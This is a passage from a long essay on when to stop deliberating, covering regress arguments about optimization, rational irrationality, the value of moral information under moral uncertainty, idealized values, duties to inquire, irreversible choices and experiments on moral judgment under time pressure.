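Under Mongin's assumption, the regress can settle only if the firm's original rule is constant, meaning that the firm makes the same amount whatever the wage. Thorstad notes that constant procedures are typically irrational because they ignore the evidence.

The result depends on the details of the model. Mongin acknowledges that the regress would look completely different if the wage did not affect costs at every level. He calls his case an argument, not an impossibility theorem.

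One reply is that people reason at only a few levels, so they never face an infinite regress. Mongin answers that someone who optimizes up to a certain level and then stops is not really optimizing, so anyone who makes this reply gives up the view they meant to defend. He also says a person can avoid the regress by optimizing up to some level and accepting the result without reconsidering it at a higher one. He classes this routine as bounded rationality and warns that it may be grossly inefficient.

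The regress is therefore a problem for the demand that every choice be optimal, including choices about how to choose. One can still stop asking at some point, but some stopping points are much better than others.

### Stopping without deliberating about it

The philosopher Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that a person should decide at some level to stop deliberating, and then act by satisficing. Thorstad does not see how satisficing helps, because a satisficer has to set an aspiration level, choose an order in which to look at the options, and know when to adjust her standard. She can deliberate about all of these, so the regress continues. If she acts without deliberating, she has no guarantee of doing well enough.

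A more promising reason to stop is that the benefit of going up another level soon becomes smaller than the value of the time it takes. Suppose that an hour with a spreadsheet would improve the saver's choice by $400 on average. An hour spent choosing between the spreadsheet and the adviser would add $40, and an hour spent deciding how to make that choice would add $4. If her time is worth $50 an hour, she should use the spreadsheet and skip the rest. The higher levels would be worth more if she planned to use the same method every year until she retired, because she would benefit from a better method each time. So no fixed level is the right place to stop for everyone.

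If the saver had to establish these figures before she could stop, the regress would start again. But they can make it sensible for her to stop even if she never works them out. Thorstad's own solution relies on a similar separation. He assesses actions, deliberation and metareasoning directly, each by its own expected consequences, so none of them is rational because of the level above it. The saver has several problems, such as how much to save and how to think about it, and each has its own answer. At the higher levels the best answer may be to do nothing. For example, Thorstad argues that twelfth-order deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth attempting. The saver can therefore be rational to stop without having deliberated about stopping.

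He also thinks that people probably face only the first few levels, because they cannot respond as rational agents to considerations at higher levels. Even metareasoning need not involve an explicit theory of one's own thinking. On one increasingly popular view, people do it largely by responding to feelings that arise as they think, such as a sense that an answer is right or that something has gone wrong.

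This separation also greatly weakens Mongin's example. At low wages, 100 units is still the right amount to make, even if paying programmers to discover it would be a mistake. Both judgments can be true because they concern different questions. Thorstad therefore has to accept that someone can think as she should and then do what she should not.

### Rational irrationality

The economist Frank Knight accepted such cases in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth. The hotel guest is an example, since her sensible way of searching can leave her with a poor choice of room. Most philosophers want to avoid saying that rationality can require irrational action.

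The standard way to avoid it, which comes from Simon, is to judge an action by the deliberation behind it, so the guest's booking is rational because her search was. Thorstad objects that this approach gives the same verdict on things that deserve different ones, and illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many highly intelligent people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

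People make this mistake when they take a shortcut and treat "$1.00 more than the ball" as simply "$1.00". They seem to have some sense of the risk. Thorstad cites experiments in which people took longer and felt less sure of their answers on problems like this than on versions without the tempting wrong answer. They have to use metareasoning to decide whether to accept the quick answer or override it and calculate. Overriding too rarely leads to mistakes, and overriding too often wastes effort on answers that were already right.

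Suppose someone gives 100 quick answers, five of which are wrong. Checking an answer takes one minute, and each uncorrected mistake is as bad for her as losing ten minutes. If she checks everything, she loses 100 minutes, and if she checks nothing, she loses the equivalent of 50. Now suppose she checks only the ten answers she doubts, which include four of the five wrong ones. She spends ten minutes checking and loses the equivalent of ten more to the mistake she missed, for a total of 20. This is by far the best of the three policies, even though it leaves one mistake uncorrected.

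If the error she missed was in the bat-and-ball problem, Thorstad would say that her metareasoning was rational but her shortcut and her belief were not. Someone who judges everything by the procedure that produced it would have to call the answer of 10 cents rational too, which is hard to accept, since she would withdraw that answer as soon as anyone showed her the sum. Showing that people's override policies are good, however, requires looking at their record over many problems, not one example. Thorstad cites some evidence of this kind, which is that people tend not to make the mistake when researchers change the numbers in the puzzle.

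### Stopping rules that nobody reasoned their way to

The same test applies to any stopping rule, whatever its origin. The radiologist may have picked up from her mother the habit of giving a hard decision at most three evenings. Her hospital may have set its Friday deadline to suit the payroll office. A reasoning model may stop where training has made it likely to stop. Any of these rules can be good even if nobody reasoned their way to it. The test is how the rule compares with the other available rules, counting both the mistakes it allows and the time it saves across all the decisions it governs. A single good or bad decision is not enough to justify or condemn it.

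A good rule should also take the stakes into account. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, a blog post about his theory, Thorstad says that, other things being equal, it is better to think quickly about less important matters and slowly about more important ones. Someone who spent an hour on every decision would take far too long to choose a box of corn flakes and probably too little time to decide how to care for a parent.

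On Thorstad's account, a rational person stops at the right moment and does so in response to the reasons that make it right. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, he calls an inquiry right if it promotes the most value, and suggests judging this by the value one could expect given the total evidence. If the radiologist stops on Sunday because she senses that she is repeating the same thoughts, and she is, her decision may be both right and rational. If she stops at the best moment only because she is exhausted, she has done the right thing by luck.

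### Objections to Thorstad's account

Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens an online discussion of Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds*, with three critics and his replies. Alexandra Peláez argues that inquiry has standards of its own that do not depend on whether it is worth the time. Investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but someone can still do it well or badly, depending on how she treats her sources and the evidence against her view. Thorstad replies that his theory is compatible with this, since an inquiry can be good of its kind even if nobody should carry it out. The reply is fair, but Peláez's point limits what a stopping rule's overall performance can show, because a rule might save enough time to be worth having while regularly leaving people with poorly examined opinions.

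Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's theory is too demanding. If people should always inquire in whatever way does the most good, they should be finding out how to help others instead of reading celebrity gossip, so most people are highly irrational inquirers. This is awkward for Thorstad, who wants to show that many apparent biases are rational responses to limited time and ability. Quanbeck would add less demanding standards, by which someone could be rational in pursuing her own goals or the truth even if she could do more good in another way.

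Thorstad replies that good options are often easy to find even when the best one is not, and that defenders of his view could treat rationality as a matter of degree. He thinks extra standards could require even more sacrifice. For example, a purely intellectual standard might require everyone to live like the philosopher Derek Parfit, who ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth. Treating rationality as a matter of degree makes the theory easier to apply to stopping, since hardly anyone stops at exactly the best moment. But defenders who do this concede part of Quanbeck's point, because being fairly rational is less than the theory originally required.

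Jeremy Shipley accepts most of Thorstad's theory but asks how much evidence is enough. He thinks only evidence can be a reason to believe something, but practical and moral considerations can affect how much evidence a person needs. The radiologist might reasonably want more evidence that a nursing home is safe than that its food is good. Thorstad says his theory allows this but does not require it. If Shipley is right, how bad an error would be affects both when the radiologist should stop investigating and whether her beliefs are justified when she stops.

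Judging an inquiry by its results requires some view of which results are good, and none of the three disputes this. Thorstad's broad list of things that may be valuable in themselves includes health, wealth, knowledge and understanding. This list is enough to assess the saver's hour with her spreadsheet, but not to decide how much the radiologist's time with her father is worth compared with her work.

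## Philosophical argument: pricing further thought when values are in question

The radiologist does not know how strong a claim her father has to her own care, rather than good care from somebody else. One approach is to treat this doubt like her doubt about a nursing home's staffing. She would treat each moral view as a hypothesis, judge how likely it is to be true, and work out how much she could expect her choice to improve if she knew more.

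MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) set out this method in *Moral Uncertainty*. They start from information value theory, which, as far as they know, analysts had used only to estimate the value of learning facts about the world, such as whether it will rain on an ice-cream seller's stall. They extend the calculation to moral information, which is any evidence, argument, experience or intuition that should change how much one believes a moral view. The radiologist might get some from an article about what grown children owe their parents, from a friend who nursed her own mother, or from a week in her father's house.

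### A worked example

Suppose the radiologist has narrowed her choice to two options. Under option A she keeps working and pays for good care. Under option B she gives up her job and looks after her father herself. She is torn between two moral views. On view H, what matters is that somebody looks after him well. On view N, it also matters a great deal that the person is his daughter. Her credence, or degree of belief, is 0.7 in H and 0.3 in N, and she rates the options like this:

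| Option | Worth if H is right | Worth if N is right | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep working | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: care for him herself | 2 | 25 | 8.9 |

If she has to act now, she should choose A, which is worth 10. If she could first find out for certain which view is right, she would choose A under H and B under N, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 25 = 14.5. Perfect moral information is therefore worth up to 4.5 to her.

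She is unlikely to become certain. Suppose instead that a month of reading and talking to people would identify the right view 80 per cent of the time, whichever view that is. There are then four possibilities:

| Right view | View the inquiry favours | Probability | Her choice | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | 0.56 | A | 10 |
| H | N | 0.14 | B | 2 |
| N | N | 0.24 | B | 25 |
| N | H | 0.06 | A | 10 |

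She is right to follow the inquiry when it favours N, because her credence in N should then rise from 0.3 to about 0.63, which makes B worth about 16.5. Weighting the four results by their probabilities gives an expected value of 12.48. The inquiry is therefore worth up to 2.48, and she should do it if she and her father would lose less than that by spending the month on it.

The inquiry leaves her choice unchanged 62 per cent of the time. She gains 15 in 24 per cent of cases and loses 8 in the other 14 per cent. So she could inquire carefully, follow the result and end up worse off than if she had never started.

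If the inquiry were right only 55 per cent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because she should choose A whatever the result. A second inquiry, equally reliable and independent of the first, would be worth less than the first. If the first favoured H, a second could not change her choice by itself, since a result for N would only bring her credence back to 0.3. If the first favoured N, a second would be worth about 0.46. At a cost of 2 per inquiry, she should stop after one, whatever the result.

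### How much moral thought could be worth

MacAskill and colleagues apply the method to the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. She can fund malaria nets, which would provide the equivalent of 100,000 years of healthy human life, or a campaign to get hens out of cages. She is 99 per cent sure that better conditions for hens have no moral value, but gives 1 per cent credence to a view on which the campaign would be worth 3.8 million healthy years. The campaign's expected worth is 38,000 years, so for now she should pay for the nets.

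Perfect information would give her a 1 per cent chance of gaining 3.7 million years of life, or 37,000 years on average. At $100 a year of life, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for that information. Studying the philosophical literature instead would be worth about $2.3 million if she believed that majority opinion there was right 90 per cent of the time, about $300,000 at 75 per cent, and nothing at 70 per cent.

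Another of their examples is Sophie, a student who could become a lawyer and support her family or work for a charity that saves lives abroad. She is 95 per cent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5 per cent confident that they matter equally. If her career will last forty years, she should be willing to give up a little over sixteen of them to know for certain which view is right. That is the most that certainty would be worth to her. MacAskill and colleagues do not advise her to study for that long, since she might learn most of what she needs in a few years. They add that the years she gives up may be worth more than average, because people often do the most good late in their careers.

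Both results depend on how reliable moral thinking is, which is hard to measure. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a person look at how many months she has spent on such questions, how often she changed her mind, and how much her decisions improved. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes of mind may only show overconfidence in each new idea. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should. The radiologist can't get a figure like 80 per cent from either tendency, but she can still ask how reliable her thinking would have to be for another month to be worthwhile, and whether she believes it is that reliable.

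### Comparing value across moral views

The worked example puts both views on one scale. The radiologist must know that A is better on H and B is better on N, and she must also be able to say that wrongly choosing A (a loss of 15) is nearly twice as bad as wrongly choosing B (a loss of 8).

Suppose she multiplies every figure for N by the same number. N still favours B over A to the same degree in its own terms, but the price of thinking changes, and so may her choice:

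| Weight she gives to N's figures | Better option now | Worth of perfect information | Worth of the 80 per cent inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | A | 2.25 | 0.68 |
| As above | A | 4.5 | 2.48 |
| Double | B | 5.6 | 2.68 |

If the inquiry uses up 1 unit of value, she should skip it in the first row and carry it out in the other two. Multiplying N's figures by only 1.25 puts B ahead.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a man deciding whether to eat chicken. He is unsure whether an animal's welfare matters as much as a human's or only 1/10,000 as much. On the 1/10,000 view, eating chicken scores 99. Its score on the equal view depends on how he makes the two equal. If he raises the value of animal welfare, eating chicken scores −9,900, so even a small credence in equality is a strong reason not to eat it. If he instead lowers the value of human welfare, it scores only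 −0.99, and he can more or less ignore the risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes several ways to set the scale. One is to find something that both views value equally. The radiologist could do this if H and N agree about how much better good paid care for her father is than no care. She could set no care at 0 and paid care at 10 on both views, and measure everything else against that difference. The method works less well for views with little in common, such as Kant's ethics and utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much welfare as possible.

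Ted Lockhart proposed giving the views equal influence by making the gap between the best and worst available options the same size on each. That would shrink N's gap of 15 to match H's gap of 8, and the month's inquiry would be worth only 0.8. But the available options change from one decision to the next, so the exchange rate between the views changes too. Someone who follows Lockhart's rule can therefore make a series of choices that is worse than another available series on every view she takes seriously.

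The radiologist could avoid the comparison by acting on whichever view she believes most. She would then know that the inquiry might change her choice, but she could not measure how much the change was worth. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, makes a similar point about theories of how much risk to accept, arguing that learning which is right has no well-defined value unless one can compare their verdicts. Harris thinks people can compare value across moral theories only sometimes, which would leave the value of some moral thinking undefined, even in principle.

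Other philosophers, including Weatherson, Harman and Hedden, deny that a person's moral beliefs affect what she ought to do. If N is true, they would say, the radiologist ought to care for her father herself, however low her credence in N. Thinking could still help her discover this, but she could not defend stopping at A by saying that her credence in N was only 0.3. Their opponents answer that she has to decide somehow and can rely only on her uncertain beliefs.

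### When reflection changes the thinker

So far, thinking has helped the radiologist find out which view was right all along, but it might instead change her values. Suppose that she rates A at 10 and B at 6 before a month of reflection. Afterwards she rates A at 4 and B at 9, and she resigns. She has lost 4 by her old values (10 − 6) but gained 5 by her new ones (9 − 4).

She cannot settle the matter by subtracting 4 from 5. The two sets of ratings may not share a scale, and even if they do, she would need a reason to count both. The fact that she will be glad afterwards doesn't help much either. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, points out that someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him see the brainwashing as enlightenment. If later approval were enough, almost any process for changing someone's values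 would be acceptable.

Learning and changing differ in how predicting the result should affect her now. If she were certain that a sound inquiry would convince her of N, she ought to believe N already, as with her estimate of home B. But she might be certain that a month in her father's house would make her want to stay, and still have no wish to stay now.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He would think afterward that the novel had shown him a better way to live, though before reading it he may reasonably think of it as brainwashing. He can forecast the result perfectly and still not know whether he should read it.

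### Fixed goals and uncertain goals

An agent with a fixed final goal gains nothing, by that goal's standard, from reconsidering it. Carlsmith describes an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a special slot in its design. The robot has reason to think about how to make paperclips, because better methods produce more of them. But if it considers replacing its goal, it judges the replacement by how many paperclips would result. With a different goal, it would choose whatever served that goal best, which could produce at most as many paperclips as the choice it would have made under its original goal.

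The same is true of the radiologist if her old ratings are fixed and final. Her best option is A, at 10. Reflection gains her nothing if she still chooses A and loses her 4 if she switches to B, even before she counts the time. An agent with a fixed final goal would accept a new goal only if having it served the old one. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might accept one if somebody offered to build a paperclip factory in return.

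Now suppose she is unsure which ratings are right. She has a credence of 0.7 in the old ones and 0.3 in the new ones, and she can compare them on one scale. A is then worth 8.2 and B is worth 6.9. If she could find out for certain by reflecting which ratings were right, she would expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, a gain of 1.5 over choosing A now. An agent uncertain of its goal can therefore have good reason to examine it. It would stop when the chance of further thought changing its choices became too small to justify the effort.

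This works only if the result of the reflection depends on which ratings are right. If a month in her father's house would lead her to the new ratings whether or not they are right, she learns nothing from it about which are right. She should still choose A, and if the month makes her choose B, she loses 1.3 on average by her present judgment. Uncertainty about her values gives her a reason to reflect, but not to undergo every experience that would change her mind.

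Nobody can look up a person's values in a slot, as they could with the paperclip robot. Carlsmith describes human beliefs, values and habits of thought as a tangled mess. The radiologist has some firm commitments, some impulses she would disown, and some questions she hasn't settled. Whether more thought would improve her choice depends on what that thought is meant to do.

### Reflection as discovery

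If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, reflection is an attempt to find them. MacAskill and colleagues' method fits this picture best. The radiologist should use the same stopping rule as with the nursing homes. More thought improves her choice on average if she correctly judges how reliable each argument is.

Lukas Gloor's essay *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* asks when a thinker should begin to form convictions, by which he means opinions she protects from further change. If there are moral truths to find, he thinks she should form convictions when she knows enough to recognize those truths, but he doubts that they exist. In his view, an idea like "doing good impartially" can be worked out in several equally defensible ways, just as "athletic fitness" can mean the fitness of a marathon runner or of a sprinter.

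### Reflection as an approach to idealized values

On a second view, what is valuable for a person depends on what she would value under better conditions, for instance if she had all the relevant information, imagined it vividly and had resolved her inconsistencies. She can then be wrong about her values even if there is no moral truth independent of her. Carlsmith calls this view idealizing subjectivism and says it had been something like his best guess about ethics.

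It seems to support a rule much like the one for discovery. Gloor says it is worth spending time on working out one's idealized values if the gain in clarity outweighs what one could have achieved by acting in the meantime. But the radiologist can only estimate this if there is some definite set of values that she would arrive at. Carlsmith examines three ways of specifying the ideal conditions and finds problems with each:

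- She could use a standard that does not depend on her attitudes, such as full information. But a being that knew everything would need a mind so unlike hers that she might have no reason to trust it. The order in which she learned things might also affect where she ended up.
- She could use the kind of reflection that she now prefers. But she may be torn about that too, and her preference could be a mistake that better reflection would correct.
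- She could use the kind of reflection that an ideal version of herself would prefer. But she would need to know what counts as ideal before she could say what that version would prefer.

It is also hard to say, on this picture, when ideal reflection is complete. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would want after a thousand years of thought, with further copies checking every step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. A longer process could always catch a mistake that a shorter one missed.

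He suggests that people might tolerate a good deal of this vagueness. His possible idealized selves may disagree about many things, but hardly any would devote their lives to eating bricks. The radiologist can use the same idea to decide when to stop thinking. If nearly every version of herself that she has reason to trust would make the same choice about her father, she doesn't need to work out which is the most ideal. If they would disagree, more thought may help, but it may also just bring her closer to one of several answers she could equally well have reached.

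Gloor gives reasons to expect many such paths. He imagines a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser and virtual-reality experiments, where someone could reflect for as long as she liked. She would still have to decide whom to talk to, which arguments to hear first, and whether to alter her own mind. Years alone or the company of people she wanted to impress might distort her judgment. With the outside world on pause, she might lose the urgency that had made her care about other people's suffering. She could also spend centuries in simulated pleasures and forget that she had come to reflect.

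### Reflection as construction

Carlsmith concludes that people cannot always be trying to match some better version of themselves and must "actively create" themselves, often before reflection is complete. On this third view, caring for her father is central to the radiologist's life partly because she commits herself to it. She can learn more about what each life would be like, but she would still have to make the commitment herself.

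The view that people construct their values gives no formula for when to stop thinking. A person can stop once she understands her options well enough to commit to one and stand by it. More thought need not improve the result, because beyond some point there may be no standard for it to approach. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary, though he thinks it differs from picking between options one is indifferent between.

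Gloor, whose own position lies between idealization and construction, holds that there is no correct time to commit either. Someone could put off forming convictions until she had reflected under far better conditions, but she would have to rely on her current judgment to choose those conditions. If she can trust herself to do that, he argues, she may also be entitled to trust some of her moral convictions now. He still thinks most people should keep a fairly open mind, because earlier generations overlooked serious wrongs and later ones may find more.

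People who already have firm convictions also risk losing something by continuing to reflect. Suppose someone suspects that there is no moral truth to discover, but wonders whether to keep her mind open in case there is. Gloor says that she loses nothing by reflecting further if every moral outlook seems arbitrary to her. But if she has already found one that she wants to organize her life around, she could lose something she cares about by going back to open-ended reflection. Her reason to go back is then only as strong as her credence that there is a truth to find.

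Correcting factual mistakes makes sense on all three pictures. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is an unconscious robot. Similarly, if the radiologist believes her father wants her at home, but he would hate to be the reason she gave up her career, she should find that out before committing to anything.

### Is there a duty to think further?

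The radiologist may feel that she owes it to her father to think harder, whatever she expects to gain. Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, considers whether people have duties of this kind and objects to free-standing duties to gather information, which do not derive from any other duty. In her view, such duties are bad advice, too vague, or impossible to justify. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) gives as examples a duty to question all of one's beliefs, which is poor advice, and a duty to reflect to some reasonable degree, which is too vague to be useful.

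Duties to inquire more plausibly derive from other duties. In an example from Pongiglione's (2021) *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, a driver backing into a parking space should check that nobody is behind the car because she has a duty not to hurt people. On this account, the radiologist has to think about her father's care because of what she may owe him, and she has no duty to continue once thinking no longer helps her do right by him.

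Smith argues that some moral theories cannot accommodate even these derived duties. She means subjective deontological theories, on which people have duties, such as keeping promises, whose requirements depend on what the person believes. Lee-Stronach's *Duty and Ignorance* explains the argument using one of Smith's cases. A manager must dismiss either Max or Mina. It would be fairest to dismiss the less productive one, but the manager has no idea who that is. She could spend a day finding out, or dismiss Max at once because he joined more recently.

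Intuitively, she should find out. But Smith thinks deontologists must hold that people earn no moral credit for fulfilling duties they create for themselves. Otherwise, everyone ought to make promises just to be able to keep them. If the manager investigates, she creates a duty to dismiss whoever turns out to be less productive, and she earns no moral credit for fulfilling it. So she has no reason to believe that investigating will produce the most moral value, and no duty to investigate.

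Lee-Stronach replies that deontologists should look at the manager's degrees of belief, not only at what she fully believes. Suppose dismissing the right person scores 0 and dismissing the wrong one scores about −1. If she is about equally confident in each possibility, dismissing Max now has an expected score of about −0.5, while investigating first has an expected score of 0. She should therefore investigate unless spending the day on it lowers the score by more than about 0.5, even if fulfilling the duty earns her no credit. In *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (2016), Philip Swenson also defends these theories against Smith, proposing principles for how they should assign moral weight to actions.

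The reply also works for the radiologist, but with a complication. The manager knows what fairness requires and lacks only the facts about Max and Mina. The radiologist is unsure what her duties are, so she can derive a duty to reflect only from duties she might have, weighted by how likely and how serious they are. This requires the same comparison across moral views that makes the value of moral information hard to estimate.

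Even if she stops too soon and wrongs her father, she may not deserve blame. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two rival views. Volitionists would blame her only if she was aware she had to inform herself better. Attributionists would blame her if her ignorance came from a lack of moral concern. If she stopped from exhaustion and did not realize she needed to think further, she might escape blame on either view.

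### Beginning with what costs nothing irreplaceable

The worked example gave the radiologist two options, each requiring a sacrifice. In practice she must also decide which options to think about. Seidman (2020) argues in *Reasons Not to Consider Our Options* that a person can have good reasons not to consider an option even if it is the one she has most reason to choose.

His main argument concerns goods whose loss nothing of the same kind can make up for. Another $100 fully makes up for a loss of $100. If the radiologist misses her father's last years, no other good will replace them, and the same may be true of the work she has spent her life learning to do. Seidman thinks it reasonable in such cases to begin with only "no-regrets" options. She should consider others once keeping to these requires an intolerable sacrifice.

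The radiologist might therefore start by asking whether she could work three days a week, move her father in with her and hire a carer for those days, or whether she could share the care with her brother. As long as she has a fair chance of finding such an arrangement, she doesn't need to ask whether she would rather sacrifice her career or her time with her father. She has to ask that question if he is unsafe and every such arrangement has fallen through.

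This is a kind of satisficing in which she accepts an option as good enough if it loses her nothing irreplaceable. It can lead her to miss the best option. If N is right, caring for her father full-time is worth 25, but she might settle for a part-time arrangement worth 12 without considering full-time care. However, she avoids having to assign numbers to things she may have no good way to compare. She also protects her existing values, since people who never consider giving something up are less likely to talk themselves out of caring about it. This helps her if those values are sound, but not if they are what she most needs to examine.

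### Irreversible choices

The radiologist has more reason to keep thinking if she cannot undo her choice. Suppose her credence in N rises to 0.4. B is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 25 = 11.2, which is more than A, still worth 10. But if she resigns, the hospital will fill her post and she will not get it back.

She could instead keep working for another month, carry out the inquiry that is right 80 per cent of the time, and then decide. Her expected result would be 13.84, minus whatever she loses by waiting. She should therefore wait if she would lose less than 2.64 by doing so, even though resigning now looks better than staying at work. Waiting has value because the inquiry might favour H, in which case she will be glad to have kept her job. If no likely result could change her mind, she would gain nothing by waiting, even if the choice were irreversible.

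When a choice is irreversible, people have a reason to keep the other option open, but they do not always have to carry on as before to do so. If the hospital would give the radiologist six months' unpaid leave, she could start caring for her father on Monday and go on thinking. Smith remarks in another paper that people often can and should put off a decision until they have better information. But waiting also has effects she cannot undo. Her father may have another stroke, or become too confused to enjoy her company. Harris describes every decision as forced, because the only alternative to deciding now is to go on deliberating. The radiologist therefore has to compare the permanent losses she risks by acting with those she risks by waiting.

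Reflection can be irreversible too. Six months at home might change what she wants from her life, and Carlsmith's altruist cannot unread the novel. If she is afraid of losing a commitment she now values, she could begin with the kinds of thinking least likely to weaken it. For example, she could ask her father what he wants, and spend a weekend with him before asking for six months' leave.

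## Laboratory experiments: moral judgment under time pressure

If the hospital wanted the radiologist's answer this afternoon instead of on Friday, she might decide differently. Psychologists have studied how time affects moral decisions on a much smaller scale, by giving people moral problems and either hurrying them or making them wait. Most of the problems concern strangers, and most of the time limits are under a minute.

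### The dual-process prediction

In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a very large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Psychologists call these sacrificial dilemmas. Approving of the sacrifice because it saves more lives is an outcome-based judgment, which researchers usually label utilitarian. Rejecting it because killing is wrong is a rule-based judgment, which they label deontological. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger.

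The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process model, in which a quick emotional reaction against harming someone favours the rule-based answer, while slower, more effortful reasoning about harms and benefits favours the outcome-based one. The emotional reaction is strong in the footbridge dilemma, so few people override it. If deliberation moves people from rule-based to outcome-based judgments, cutting it short should leave more of them with rule-based ones.

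Researchers test this prediction with time limits or with cognitive load, a second task that takes up attention or memory while someone decides. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes a load experiment by Greene and others. The text of each dilemma appeared one character at a time above a stream of digits, and people under load had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) note in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* that the extra task did not change how often the 82 participants approved of the sacrifice. But it slowed their outcome-based judgments by about three quarters of a second, without slowing their rule-based ones. Greene's team took this as a sign that outcome-based judgments need more effort.

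In other early studies, the judgments themselves changed. *Dual processes and moral conflict*, by Białek and De Neys, lists several in which a time limit or a memory task sometimes made outcome-based judgments less common. These studies were often small. One of the best known, by Suter and Hertwig, had only 67 people in its time-pressure experiment.

### Hurrying one group and delaying another

Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. They gave 543 of them at most 35 seconds for each of four dilemmas. The other 559 had to wait 35 seconds before answering, then could take as long as they liked. Besides the switch and footbridge cases, participants judged whether a hospital watchman should divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one, and whether to throw a dying man out of an overloaded lifeboat to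 save everyone else.

| Dilemma | Outcome-based judgments under time pressure | Outcome-based judgments after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The difference between the averages is not statistically significant (p = 0.103) and is in the opposite direction to the prediction. Calculated from the published figures, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of time pressure on outcome-based judgments runs from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of about seven. A large fall is therefore unlikely, at least with this time limit.

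The footbridge result is the hardest to reconcile with Greene's model. Hurried people should have been especially reluctant to push the stranger, but they were more willing, and the difference was statistically significant. Only the lifeboat answers moved in the predicted direction, and that difference was borderline significant.

The time pressure may have been too weak. Tinghög and colleagues tested their method in a separate session with a puzzle about jelly beans, and hurried people made the tempting mistake more often (33.8 per cent against 18.3 per cent). But the limit in that session was seven seconds rather than 35. In a later experiment with the same 35-second limit, hurried participants averaged 21 seconds per moral scenario, so many of them had time left.

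In a second experiment, Tinghög and colleagues tested cognitive load on 311 Swedish students. Some had to watch a silent seven-minute video while ignoring words that appeared on the screen. Others also had to remember seven-digit numbers while they judged the dilemmas. The students under load made outcome-based judgments 46.0 per cent of the time, against 50.7 per cent for the control group. This difference is in the predicted direction but again not significant (p = 0.110), and with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The difference was significant only for the fumes dilemma, where the rate was 80 per cent in the control group and 69 per cent under load.

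### Pooling the studies

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas, with 14,003 participants in total. Some studies limited participants' time or put them under cognitive load. Others used instructions or puzzles to encourage or discourage reflection, or tired or stressed participants beforehand.

More deliberation was associated with slightly more outcome-based judgments. The pooled effect was 0.06 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). On a question that divides people evenly, an effect of this size would change fewer than three answers in a hundred.

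Even this estimate may be too high. Rehren found few small published studies with results against the theory, which suggests that researchers or journals had left some unpublished. When he used a standard method to fill in 17 presumably missing results, the estimate fell to −0.02. A second method gave −0.11, though it tends to overcorrect.

Defenders of the model can cite the studies that confirmed their time limits or other methods had worked as intended. In those studies, the effect was 0.11 and statistically significant. However, the pooled effect was −0.09 in studies that combined several methods, which should have affected deliberation most, and 0.03 in studies that used only dilemmas like the footbridge, where the model's predictions should hold best.

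Defenders of the model could also reply that time limits and memory tasks do not suppress deliberation, or that sacrificial dilemmas are a poor measure of outcome-based thinking. Rehren answers that accepting either reply would also mean discarding much of the evidence for the model. He is right, but if the methods don't work, the pooled result is weak evidence about how deliberation affects judgment.

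The results also varied widely, mostly between measurements within the same study. An average near zero could therefore combine real effects in opposite directions, as the footbridge and lifeboat answers suggest. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the effect of time pressure may also depend on a person's level of one form of impulsivity.

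### A fast answer and a considered one from the same person

An experiment that hurries one group and delays another can show that the groups' answers differ on average, but not which people would have changed their minds. The two-response method, which De Neys (2020) describes in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, addresses this by asking each person twice. Participants first give the answer that comes to mind, under a strict deadline and while remembering something such as a complicated visual pattern. They then see the same dilemma again, without the deadline or the memory task, and take as long as they like to give a final answer.

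If Greene's model is right, people whose final answer is outcome-based should often have started with a rule-based one. Bago and De Neys tested this in four studies in *The intuitive greater good* (2019). Some participants did switch in this way, but in the vast majority of cases where the final answer was outcome-based, the hurried answer had been too. Seven later studies used the same method with economic games and found a similar pattern for selfish and generous choices.

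People may repeat an answer partly to stay consistent with what they just said, so the method could understate how much thinking afresh would change their answers. But a wish to be consistent would not explain why so many hurried answers were outcome-based.

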